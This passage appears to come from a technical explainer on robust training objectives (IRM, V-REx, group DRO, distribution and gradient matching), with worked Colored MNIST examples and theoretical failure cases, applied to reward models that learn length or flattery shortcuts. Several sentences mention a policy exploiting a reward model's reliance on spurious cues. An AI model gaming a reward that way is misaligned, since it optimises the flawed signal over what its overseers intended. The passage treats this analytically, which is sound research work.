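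The average loss is linear in the data distribution, so the same weights apply to the losses. For the colour rule, $8\times0.5094-7\times0.3360=1.72$, which is its loss in the test environment. Two training losses are enough to predict the test loss here because only agreement with colour changes between environments. Extrapolation can also go too far, since weights of 10 and $-9$ would imply an impossible agreement of $-10\%$.

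Krueger and colleagues' first objective, MM-REx (minimax risk extrapolation), minimises the loss of the worst mixture whose weights sum to 1 and do not fall below a chosen $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e.$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, this is the loss of the worst training environment. At $-0.5$, colour agrees with the label 75% of the time in the worst mixture, as often as shape does. Below $-0.5$, shape is the better cue in the worst case, however confident the colour rule's predictions are. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls further, any gap between the losses is penalised more heavily, until only models with equal losses are acceptable.

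V-REx reaches the same limit more simply, by adding the variance of the losses to their mean:

$$\frac1m\sum_eR_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

With two environments, MM-REx amounts to penalizing the absolute gap between the losses, and V-REx to penalizing the square of that gap. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and suggest that this is because its gradients are smoother. The 2021 version of their paper sums the losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the values of $\beta$ below.

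The colour rule's losses of 0.336 and 0.509 have a variance of 0.0075, while the shape rule's losses have zero variance. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the shape rule when $\beta$ exceeds $0.1396/0.00752\approx18.6$, the same threshold as for IRMv1. But the two objectives differ if training can also adjust the colour rule's confidence. The gap between the colour rule's losses is $0.1z$, so lowering its confidence reduces the variance. At a confidence of 0.68, its losses are 0.461 and 0.536, and the V-REx objective is lower for the shape rule only when $\beta$ exceeds about 45.

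A model that can combine both cues keeps some weight on colour at any finite $\beta$, because a small weight lowers the mean loss in proportion to its size but raises the variance only in proportion to its square. At $\beta=1{,}000$ the weight is about 0.09 on colour and 1.10 on shape, so shape decides whenever the two cues disagree.

V-REx needs only a small change to an ordinary training loop. Each step draws a batch from every environment, computes the batch losses, adds $\beta$ times their variance to their mean and updates the model. The effect is to reweight the environments, since the gradient of each loss $R_e$ gets the weight

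$$\frac1m\big[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean loss. Under the colour rule, the first environment's weight becomes negative once $\beta$ passes 5.8, and the update then deliberately makes the model worse there. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but a model that gives up colour has to lose accuracy where colour worked best.

With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and MM-REx 66.1%. Krueger and colleagues mark some results in this comparison as tuned on the test set. Those results are better evidence of what the objectives can do with good settings than of how they would perform in deployment.

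The IRM and V-REx penalties also react differently to other changes. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of labels, digits or shades also differed between training environments, and V-REx beat IRM on all of them. IRM did better on synthetic regression tasks in which some environments were noisier than others, because V-REx treats unavoidable errors like any other loss. Yoshida and Slavakis combine the two ideas by extrapolating the IRM penalty across environments. They square the slope for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution.

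### Group DRO and its reweighting

Group DRO sets out to protect a model against changes in the proportions of known groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, consider every possible mixture of the groups and minimise the loss on the worst one. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective is

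$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of the data in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and shifts them gradually:

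1. Draw a group $g$ at random and an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, have losses of 0.336 and 0.509, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates of each group, the weight of the worse group would rise from 50% to 85%. In practice, the growing weight pushes that group's loss down, and the weights settle as the losses even out or the worst group stops improving. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the average of the models over $T$ steps converges to the optimum with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Training takes less than 5%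 longer than ordinary gradient descent.

Group DRO's solution depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a worst-group loss of 0.509, or 0.500 if its confidence is 0.80, while the shape rule's is 0.562. The group DRO objective therefore still favours the colour rule. Reweighting these environments can't change that, because colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of them. When Krueger and colleagues trained a network this way, its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% at test, only slightly better than ERM.

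Sagawa and colleagues instead form one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute. Colored MNIST then has four groups: red images with label 0, green images with label 0, red images with label 1, and green images with label 1. Colour agrees with the label in two of these groups and disagrees in the other two.

| Groups | Share of training data | Loss of colour rule | Loss of shape rule |
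|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label | 85% | 0.163 | 0.562 |
| Colour disagrees with the label | 15% | 1.897 | 0.562 |

The colour rule's worst loss is now 1.897. Making the rule less confident lowers this loss, but only to 0.693, where the rule ignores colour altogether. Shape is now the better cue, and no combination of the two does better than shape alone. If all four groups have equal weight, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it carries no information. The best model then uses only shape. Its loss is 0.562 in every group, so reweighting the groups does not change it. Group DRO reaches this solution without a penalty strength, whereas V-REx only approaches it as $\beta$ grows.

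In this example, training with equal weights on the four groups would give the same result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some fixed weighting always matches group DRO, though it may be hard to find. They also give a non-convex case in which no such weighting exists.

A network can easily memorise the training examples in a small group. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training images. They propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training puts more weight on small groups, which the network is more likely to overfit.

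### Matching distributions and gradients

Distribution matching penalises differences between the representations that a model computes in different environments. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares them through a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors. If $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one environment's features, and $b$ and $b'$ from the other's, the penalty is

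$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty is zero if feature vectors from different environments are, on average, as similar as those from the same environment. With the dot product as the kernel, the penalty is the squared distance between the environments' average feature vectors. Other kernels also measure differences in the spread and shape of the feature distributions.

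CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariances, which describe how the features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the penalty as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_A-C_B\|_F^2,$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariance matrices of the $d$ features in the two environments, and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. Training minimises it together with the prediction loss, because the CORAL loss alone might produce degenerate features, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) warns. A representation that is the same for every input, for instance, has a CORAL loss of zero.

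Adversarial matching uses a second network, the domain classifier, which tries to tell from the features which environment an example came from. With $\mathcal{L}_y$ for the prediction loss and $\mathcal{L}_d$ for the domain classifier's loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \big[\mathcal{L}_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big].$$

Training updates the domain classifier's parameters $\theta_d$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_d$ and the feature extractor's parameters $\theta_f$ to raise it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does both in one pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent on the combined network then moves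 toward a saddle point of the objective, according to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

In their basic form, these penalties do not use the task labels, so they can miss a change in the relation between a cue and the label. In Colored MNIST, half the images are red and half are green in both training environments, so a representation that contains only colour has the same distribution in both. A representation that contains both shape and colour does not, because the covariance between the two cues, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. Dropping either cue removes this mismatch, but dropping shape gives a lower prediction loss. Ramé and colleagues give the same explanation for CORAL's failure on Colored MNIST.

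Matching can also reduce accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two environments in which 50% and 90% of the examples have label 1. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier will predict label 1 equally often in both. If it predicts label 1 half the time, which suits the first environment, it can be right on at most 60% of the second. (Their paper puts the limit at 20%, but the classifier could be right on all of the 50% it labels 1 and on a further 10% that it labels 0.) Matching the features separately for each label avoids this problem and would also detect the change in colour, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that it fails if the mix of digits changes between environments.

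Gradient matching includes the labels from the start, because the gradient of a loss depends on them. Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, takes the gradient $g_e^i$ of the loss on each example $i$ and computes its variance $v_e$ within each environment, separately for every parameter. It then penalises the differences between environments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fishr}}=\frac1m\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2,\qquad v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_e^i-\bar g_e\big)^2,$$

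where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$, $\bar g_e$ the average gradient in environment $e$, and $n_e$ its number of examples. For the colour rule, the gradient with respect to the weight on colour is $-0.15$ when colour agrees with the label and $0.85$ when it does not. Its variance is 0.09 in the first environment and 0.16 in the second, so the penalty detects the difference. For the shape rule it is 0.19 in both. Training starts with ordinary ERM and adds the penalty after a warm-up period, using a moving average to steady the variances. To save memory, Ramé and colleagues usually compute the gradients only for the final layer. With settings tuned for IRM, Fishr on all layers reached 71.2% at test on Colored MNIST, compared with 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM in the same experiment.

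### The labels each method needs

The methods need different information about the training data.

| Method | Environment of each example | Spurious cue of each example | Task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | All examples |
| IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr | Yes | No | Every environment |
| Group DRO on environments | Yes | No | Every environment |
| Group DRO on label and cue | No | Yes | Every group |
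| MMD, CORAL, adversarial matching | Yes | No | At least one environment |

None of these methods needs an example's environment or group label at test time. Distribution matching can also use unlabelled data from deployment, which was its original purpose.

As Grunenwald and colleagues point out, IRM can be used without identifying the shortcut. But if colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the colour rule would have the same loss in both and a slope of zero in each, so no value of $\lambda$ or $\beta$ would make IRMv1 or V-REx select the shape rule instead. Group DRO with groups defined by label and colour would still work, because both environments would contain images whose colour disagrees with the label.

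For a reward model, some cues are easier to label than others. To label length, a program can count the words in both responses and sort the comparisons into two groups by whether the annotator preferred the longer or the shorter response. Flattery is harder to label because a person or another model must first judge how much of it each response contains.

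## When can these objectives find the stable features at all?

No training objective can protect a model against every possible change. For any yes-or-no classifier, there could be a test environment in which every label is the opposite of its prediction (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how environments differ. IRM, V-REx and group DRO make different assumptions, and each can produce a model that relies on spurious features when its assumption fails, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. IRM's most demanding condition is that it may need more environments than there are spurious features.

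### Counting environments against spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a simple model of the data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The stable features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the same in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which can differ between environments. The learner sees all the features mixed together, with no information lost. For a reward model, $y$ would record which of two responses the annotator preferred, and each feature would be a difference between the responses.

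If a feature has mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$, its best weight in a logistic regression is $2m/s^2$. IRM rules out a feature whose best weight differs between environments. But a combination of several spurious features may have the same best weight everywhere, even if none of them does on its own.

Suppose the spurious features are length and flattery, each with variance 1. The table gives the preferred response's average lead on each feature, with the best weight in brackets.

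| Annotator pool | Length | Flattery | Length + flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 (2.0) | 0.5 (1.0) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| Second | 0.5 (1.0) | 1.0 (2.0) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| Third | 1.0 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) | 2.0 (2.0) |

With only the first two pools, the sum of length and flattery satisfies IRM's constraint. Suppose accuracy is a stable feature on which the preferred response leads by 0.6 on average, with variance 1. A model that uses accuracy alone picks the preferred response 73% of the time. A model that also uses the sum does so 89% of the time. The same weights are best in both pools, so this second model also satisfies the constraint, and IRM selects it because its loss is lower. If length and flattery later become as strongly associated with rejected responses as they were with preferred ones in training, the model is right only 27% of the time.

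Linear ERM learns the same rule from the pooled data. V-REx and group DRO do not help either, because the rule's loss is the same in both pools. Adding the third pool changes what IRM learns, because no combination of length and flattery has the same best weight in all three.

The general proof follows the same steps. To pass, a combination with weights $p$ must satisfy

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

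where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. With $E$ environments, this gives $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. If $E\le d_e$ and the mean vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists. Adding that combination to the stable features gives the classifier more information, which lowers its loss. If $E>d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases only a representation without spurious features passes. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the predictor that uses only stable features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

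With fewer environments, a representation that satisfies the constraint can keep $d_e+1-E$ independent combinations of spurious features, although the classifier in their construction gives weight to only one. The counts for six spurious features are below.

| Training environments | Spurious combinations that can remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 |

With 1,000 spurious features and 10 environments, 991 combinations can remain. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gave a sufficient number of environments but did not show what happens with fewer. For three stable and six spurious features, that number is about nine, compared with seven here.

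Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on synthetic data with three stable and six spurious features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features, or 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM and also failed when the correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best predictor that uses only stable features. In a few runs six environments were enough, possibly because only one bad combination remained and it was hard to find by optimisation.

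The leftover combination can replace the stable features entirely. The researchers also prove that a predictor with no stable features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. In the example with two pools, a predictor using only length and flattery is right 86% of the time, compared with 73% for one using only accuracy. In simulations with spurious features of variance 1, this problem typically persisted until the number of environments approached the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones.

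### Rules that hold only near the training data

In the linear case, each new environment removes one combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning breaks down when the representation can be nonlinear. They construct a bad predictor as follows:

1. For each training environment and label, draw a ball around the average of the spurious features, large enough to contain almost all the examples.
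2. For an input inside any of the balls, let the representation output only the stable features.
3. For an input outside all the balls, let it output the spurious features as well.
4. Put the classifier that ERM would learn on top.

Almost all training examples lie inside the balls, where the predictor is the same as the best stable one. Only the examples outside add to the IRMv1 penalty. If the variance is 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{2d_e}$, at most a fraction $e^{-d_e/8}$ of the training data lies outside, or about 4 examples in a million with $d_e = 100$ spurious features. On those examples the predictor follows ERM's rule, which has a lower loss than the stable rule, so the predictor can look at least as good as the stable one overall.

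In a test environment far from all the balls, nearly every input lies outside them, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97% of inputs. The same construction also works against V-REx, because losses from so few examples can hardly differ between environments.

The proof shows that such predictors exist and satisfy the objectives almost perfectly, but not that training finds them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply in effect that such gaps between environments are normal when there are many features, because randomly chosen averages tend to lie far apart.

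The penalties constrain a model only on inputs like those in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments cover every input the model will receive, ERM or group DRO should do just as well. Optimising a policy against a reward model can easily produce inputs that the training environments don't cover.

### Predictors that pass the IRMv1 check without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found non-invariant models that pass the IRMv1 check in a version of Colored MNIST that reduces each image to two bits, shape and colour. In their main example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% at test. Shape is therefore the better cue even in training, which should make the problem easier than the original Colored MNIST.

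They code the labels and cues as $+1$ and $-1$ and use half the squared error as the loss. Let $a$ be the model's output when both cues point to $+1$, and $b$ its output when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$. For the mirror-image inputs, the outputs are $-a$ and $-b$. A model with $a=b$ ignores colour. IRMv1 checks the slope of the loss when all outputs are scaled up slightly, which is the average of (output − label) × output. If colour disagrees with the label in a share $\beta$ of cases, the slope works out to

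$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2-0.9a+0.1b\;+\;\beta\,(a-b)\big(1-0.8(a+b)\big).$$

This is linear in $\beta$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta$, it is zero at all of them. A model that passes the check in two environments therefore passes in every environment of this kind. The term with $\beta$ vanishes if $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The second case gives two more solutions, one of which has a lower training loss than the model that ignores colour.

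| Predictor | Output if cues agree | Output if they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (full IRM) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 thus selects a model that depends more on colour than ERM's does. Changing the colour changes its output by 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ERM's model. This dependence increases as the penalty grows.

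Full IRM considers any function on top of the representation, not just a rescaling, so it rejects the model. When shape and colour disagree, the correct output depends on how reliable colour is in each environment, so no single function is best in all of them. IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the outputs by the same factor would help. It wouldn't help this model, because its outputs are too confident for some inputs and not confident enough for others, and the two errors cancel.

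Extra environments can change which solution has the lowest loss, although they do not remove the bad solutions. According to Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 with a very strong penalty would choose the shape-only model if colour were a weak cue in the pooled data, agreeing with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average. Solving the equations for this loss also shows that the bad solutions exist only if the stable feature, shape, agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in the original Colored MNIST, so the problem does not arise there. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss when shape was right 95% of the time.

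All three predictors in the table follow shape when choosing a label, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. That might not matter to a classifier's users, but in a reward model confidence is a difference between scores, so a policy could exploit the dependence on colour. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured images with the same correlations, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, with about the same test loss. It was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately.

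Full IRM can also choose the wrong predictor when several are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct two cues that are equally reliable whenever they give any information. The second is informative more often in the training environments but less often elsewhere, so IRM chooses it even though the first has a lower worst-case loss. Enforcing the constraint exactly also fails on real samples. In another two-bit example, the researchers changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, and the only predictor that still satisfied the exact IRMv1 constraint output zero for every input. A finite penalty tolerates such noise, but someone has to choose its strength.

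### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

Whether IRM can improve on ERM depends on how the cue came to correlate with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) first considers covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input has the same expected label everywhere, as when inputs shift from everyday chat to tax law. The best prediction from the full input is already invariant, so IRM doesn't need to discard any features. If the model class contains this prediction, both methods approach it and need similar amounts of data to do so.

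The outcome is different if the label influences the cue, or if a hidden factor influences both. The cue then contains information about the label that the stable features lack, and the amount varies between environments. ERM keeps using the cue no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes close to the stable predictor if the environments are diverse enough. The number needed grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. For 10 dimensions, that is on the order of 10 environments for a linear model, 100 for a quadratic one and 1,000 for a cubic one.

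They tested this distinction on variants of Colored MNIST. In the original, colour depends on the label after the random flips, so colour helps predict which labels were flipped. In the covariate-shift variant, they coloured the images at random, did not flip any labels, and kept mostly those whose colour matched the label. The correlation between colour and label was as strong as before, but IRM did no better than ERM. When a hidden factor linked colour and label, ERM had a test error of 70% and IRM 45%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

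Human-labelled data often resembles the covariate-shift variant. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that if annotators label almost deterministically and in the same way in every environment, the expected label for a given input is already invariant. Preference data may not fit that description, since annotators often disagree and some annotator pools may favour longer responses more than others do.

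### Stable features that leave nothing for the cue to add

The later paper by Ahuja and colleagues divides problems by whether the stable features are fully informative, meaning that once they are known, nothing else in the input helps predict the label. The labels can still be noisy. If annotators judge only accuracy but click the wrong button one time in ten, accuracy is still fully informative.

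In their simplest example, one stable bit determines the label, and a spurious bit matches it with a probability above one half that varies between environments. A linear classifier makes no training errors as long as it weights the stable bit more than the spurious one. If the loss only counts errors, all such classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint, and even infinitely many of these environments would not separate them. Yet a classifier with weights of 1 and 0.9 can fail if the spurious feature takes a more extreme value than in training. The same weakness affects the reward model that always preferred the more accurate response until a policy padded its answers.

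Ahuja and colleagues propose adding an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. Suppose the spurious bit in the example matches the stable bit 90% of the time. A score that uses both bits takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits of information, whereas a score that uses only the stable bit carries 1 bit. Neither score makes training errors, so the bottleneck can select the one that uses only the stable bit without reducing training accuracy.

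If the stable features are only partially informative, as in the original Colored MNIST, dropping the cue raises the training loss. The bottleneck alone then gives no guarantee and has to be combined with IRM's constraint. For linear classification, the combination can provably succeed even if the spurious features take new values at test time, but only if the stable features stay within the range seen in training. Otherwise, several decision boundaries may fit the training data equally well, and no algorithm can reliably pick the right one. Linear regression is easier because a line fitted on one range extends beyond it. ERM is enough there if the stable features are fully informative, and IRM with enough environments also works if they are only partially informative.

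### V-REx and equal noise

V-REx requires the ideal predictor to have the same loss in every environment, so the unavoidable part of the error must not vary. Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume homoskedasticity in their theorems, meaning that the label is equally hard to predict for every input, so a change in the mix of inputs does not change the ideal predictor's loss. Under this assumption, they prove that for linear models, equal losses identify the causes of the label if, for each input variable, three environments fix it at different values. Any other model would have to satisfy a quadratic equation at three points, and a quadratic has at most two solutions. With 10 input variables, the theorem's condition requires 30 environments.

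The method can select exactly the wrong feature if the condition fails. In a model that Krueger and colleagues analyse, a stable feature $X_1$ influences the outcome $Y$, which in turn influences a spurious feature $X_2$. In a simple version,

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent noise with variances $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives a mean squared error of $\sigma_Y^2$. Using $X_2$ itself as the prediction gives an error of $\sigma_2^2$.

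If only $\sigma_2^2$ varies between environments, the stable rule has the same loss in every environment and V-REx finds it. Suppose instead that $\sigma_2^2$ is always 1, while $\sigma_Y^2$ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The stable rule then has losses of 1 and 4, and the spurious rule has a loss of 1 in both. V-REx scores the spurious rule better at any penalty strength, because both its mean loss and the variance of its losses are lower. If $\sigma_2^2$ rises to 9 in deployment, the spurious rule's error rises to 9 too.

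IRM handles this case correctly. If the variance of $X_1$ is 1, the best coefficient on $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, while the best on $X_2$ alone is 0.67 in the first and 0.83 in the second. Krueger and colleagues also tried subtracting the variance of $Y$ in each environment from its loss, but this did not solve the problem and made results worse in environments with equal noise.

For a reward model, noise could be unequal because some annotators are more careful than others and because some datasets have a larger share of close pairs.

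### Group DRO and mixtures of the training groups

Group DRO does not assume that any relation is stable. Its bound on the worst group's loss also holds for any mixture of the groups, whatever differs between them, including people's preferences.

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups. Krueger and colleagues point out that each training environment adds at most one direction in which the test data can vary and still be covered, however many dimensions the inputs have. With three groups, the mixtures form a triangle in the space of all distributions.

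Grouping by label and cue, as Sagawa and colleagues do, widens the range of mixtures, but the guarantee still covers only changes in the proportions of the chosen groups. If developers group comparisons by whether the annotator preferred the longer response, the guarantee covers a deployment in which shorter responses win more often, as long as the data within each group stays the same as in training. If flattery becomes more common within both groups, the test data is no longer a mixture of the training groups, and the guarantee doesn't apply. V-REx and MM-REx can extrapolate beyond these mixtures, but only along the directions in which the training environments already differ.

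### Cases where fewer environments are enough

Some of these limits depend on the method as much as on the data. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, consider a variant of the model with normally distributed features. They prove that ERM and IRM cannot generalize if the number of environments grows more slowly than the number of spurious features, $d_s$. They also present an algorithm that repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments and succeeds with high probability after only $O(\log d_s)$ environments. Going from 1,000 spurious features to a million would roughly double the number of environments needed, instead of multiplying it by 1,000. This result gives distribution matching some theoretical support, but only under that data model, and matching still has problems when the mix of labels differs between environments.

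Kamath and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the environments vary along a few underlying parameters. If the probabilities are analytic functions of these parameters, meaning that their values in any small region determine them everywhere, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify all the representations that full IRM counts as invariant. The two-bit environments are an example. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could start to behave differently just outside the training range. The proof for IRMv1's weaker check requires a continuous range of training environments, as does the proof for full IRM when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

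A third response keeps the available environments and strengthens the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if a model's total training loss is at most $\delta$, IRMv1's penalty, the squared slope of the loss, is at most $2L\delta$ in each environment, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change. A nonnegative loss close to zero cannot be steep under this limit, so a spurious feature that predicts the training labels almost perfectly receives almost no penalty.

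On Colored MNIST, the penalty strength $\lambda$ had to exceed about 18.6 before IRMv1 gave the shape rule a lower loss than the original colour rule. If colour agreed with the label in 99.9% of images in one training environment and 99.8% in the other, while shape still agreed in 75%, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 52,000.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose an extrapolated penalty as a remedy, and report that it gives better accuracy and calibration than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. The penalty has two versions, modelled on MM-REx and V-REx, but with the environments' penalties in place of their losses.

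Extrapolation magnifies differences between environments, so it works only if they differ. In the example with two annotator pools, the sum of length and flattery has the same distribution in both, given the label. Any penalty computed from the resulting predictions is also the same in both pools, so extrapolating it changes nothing. Strengthening the penalty would not help either, but adding a third pool would.

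### Assumptions and failures by method

| Method | What it assumes | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear representation | More environments than spurious features | A combination of spurious features satisfies the constraint at a lower loss |
| IRM, nonlinear representation | Training environments that cover the test conditions | The model follows ERM's rule away from the training data |
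| IRM compared with ERM | The expected label for a given input differs between environments | Both methods approach the same solution |
| IRMv1 | A zero slope implies true invariance | The model passes the check but relies on a cue more than ERM does |
| IRM with information bottleneck (linear classification) | Stable features stay within their training range | No algorithm can guarantee the right decision boundary |
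| V-REx | Equal unavoidable error in every environment | The model drops the stable feature and keeps the spurious one |
| Group DRO | Test data is a mixture of the training groups | The guarantee lapses, and the model may keep a shortcut |
| Matching of overall feature distributions | The same mix of labels in every environment | Matching forces prediction errors |
| Extrapolated IRM penalty | Spurious predictions differ at least slightly between environments | Extrapolation has nothing to magnify |

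## Why can a large network satisfy the objective and still rely on shortcuts?

A large network can memorise its training examples. Once it predicts all of them correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero in every environment and group, so IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO have almost nothing left to correct. The network may still rely on a shortcut for inputs it has not seen. Strong regularisation or early stopping can prevent this, but the result then depends on the strength of the penalty.

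### When every training loss is near zero

Suppose one network follows colour in Colored MNIST and memorises the 15% of training images whose colour disagrees with their label, while a second follows shape and memorises the 25% whose shape disagrees. Both fit the training data perfectly, so any objective that depends only on the training losses gives them the same value. On the test images, however, the first is right about 10% of the time and the second about 75%.

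Each method loses its force in its own way:

- **V-REx:** If every environment's loss lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$, the variance of the losses is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$.
- **IRMv1:** If the correct label leads by $z$ in log-odds, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ and its slope with respect to the dummy classifier is $-z/(1+e^z)$. At $z=10$ the loss is 0.000045 and the squared slope is 0.0000002. A penalty strength of 10,000 turns this into 0.002, but at $z=20$ the same penalty is below $10^{-10}$.
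- **Group DRO:** The update factor for a group's weight, $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, is close to 1 when the loss $\ell$ is close to zero. The weights stop changing, and the weighted loss is near zero whatever they are.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, in a simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data, however small the margin, violates the invariance property it is meant to satisfy. The paper also presents an algorithm that deliberately leaves some examples unfitted and provably learns an invariant classifier in the same setting.

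A low penalty in training is therefore weak evidence of invariance. Yoshida and Slavakis trained a Bayesian variant of IRM on Colored MNIST, with and without their extrapolation, and recorded the IRMv1 penalty over the last 50 epochs. All versions reached similarly low penalties on the training environments, but their test results differed clearly.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

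Sagawa and colleagues studied the problem on three classification tasks in which a cue predicts the label for most training examples but fails in some small groups.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
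| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. ResNet50, a pretrained image network, was fine-tuned on the two image datasets, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI.

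In the standard setting, Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The models trained with ERM and with group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. To prevent such a close fit, they either raised the L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after one epoch for ResNet50 and three for BERT. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

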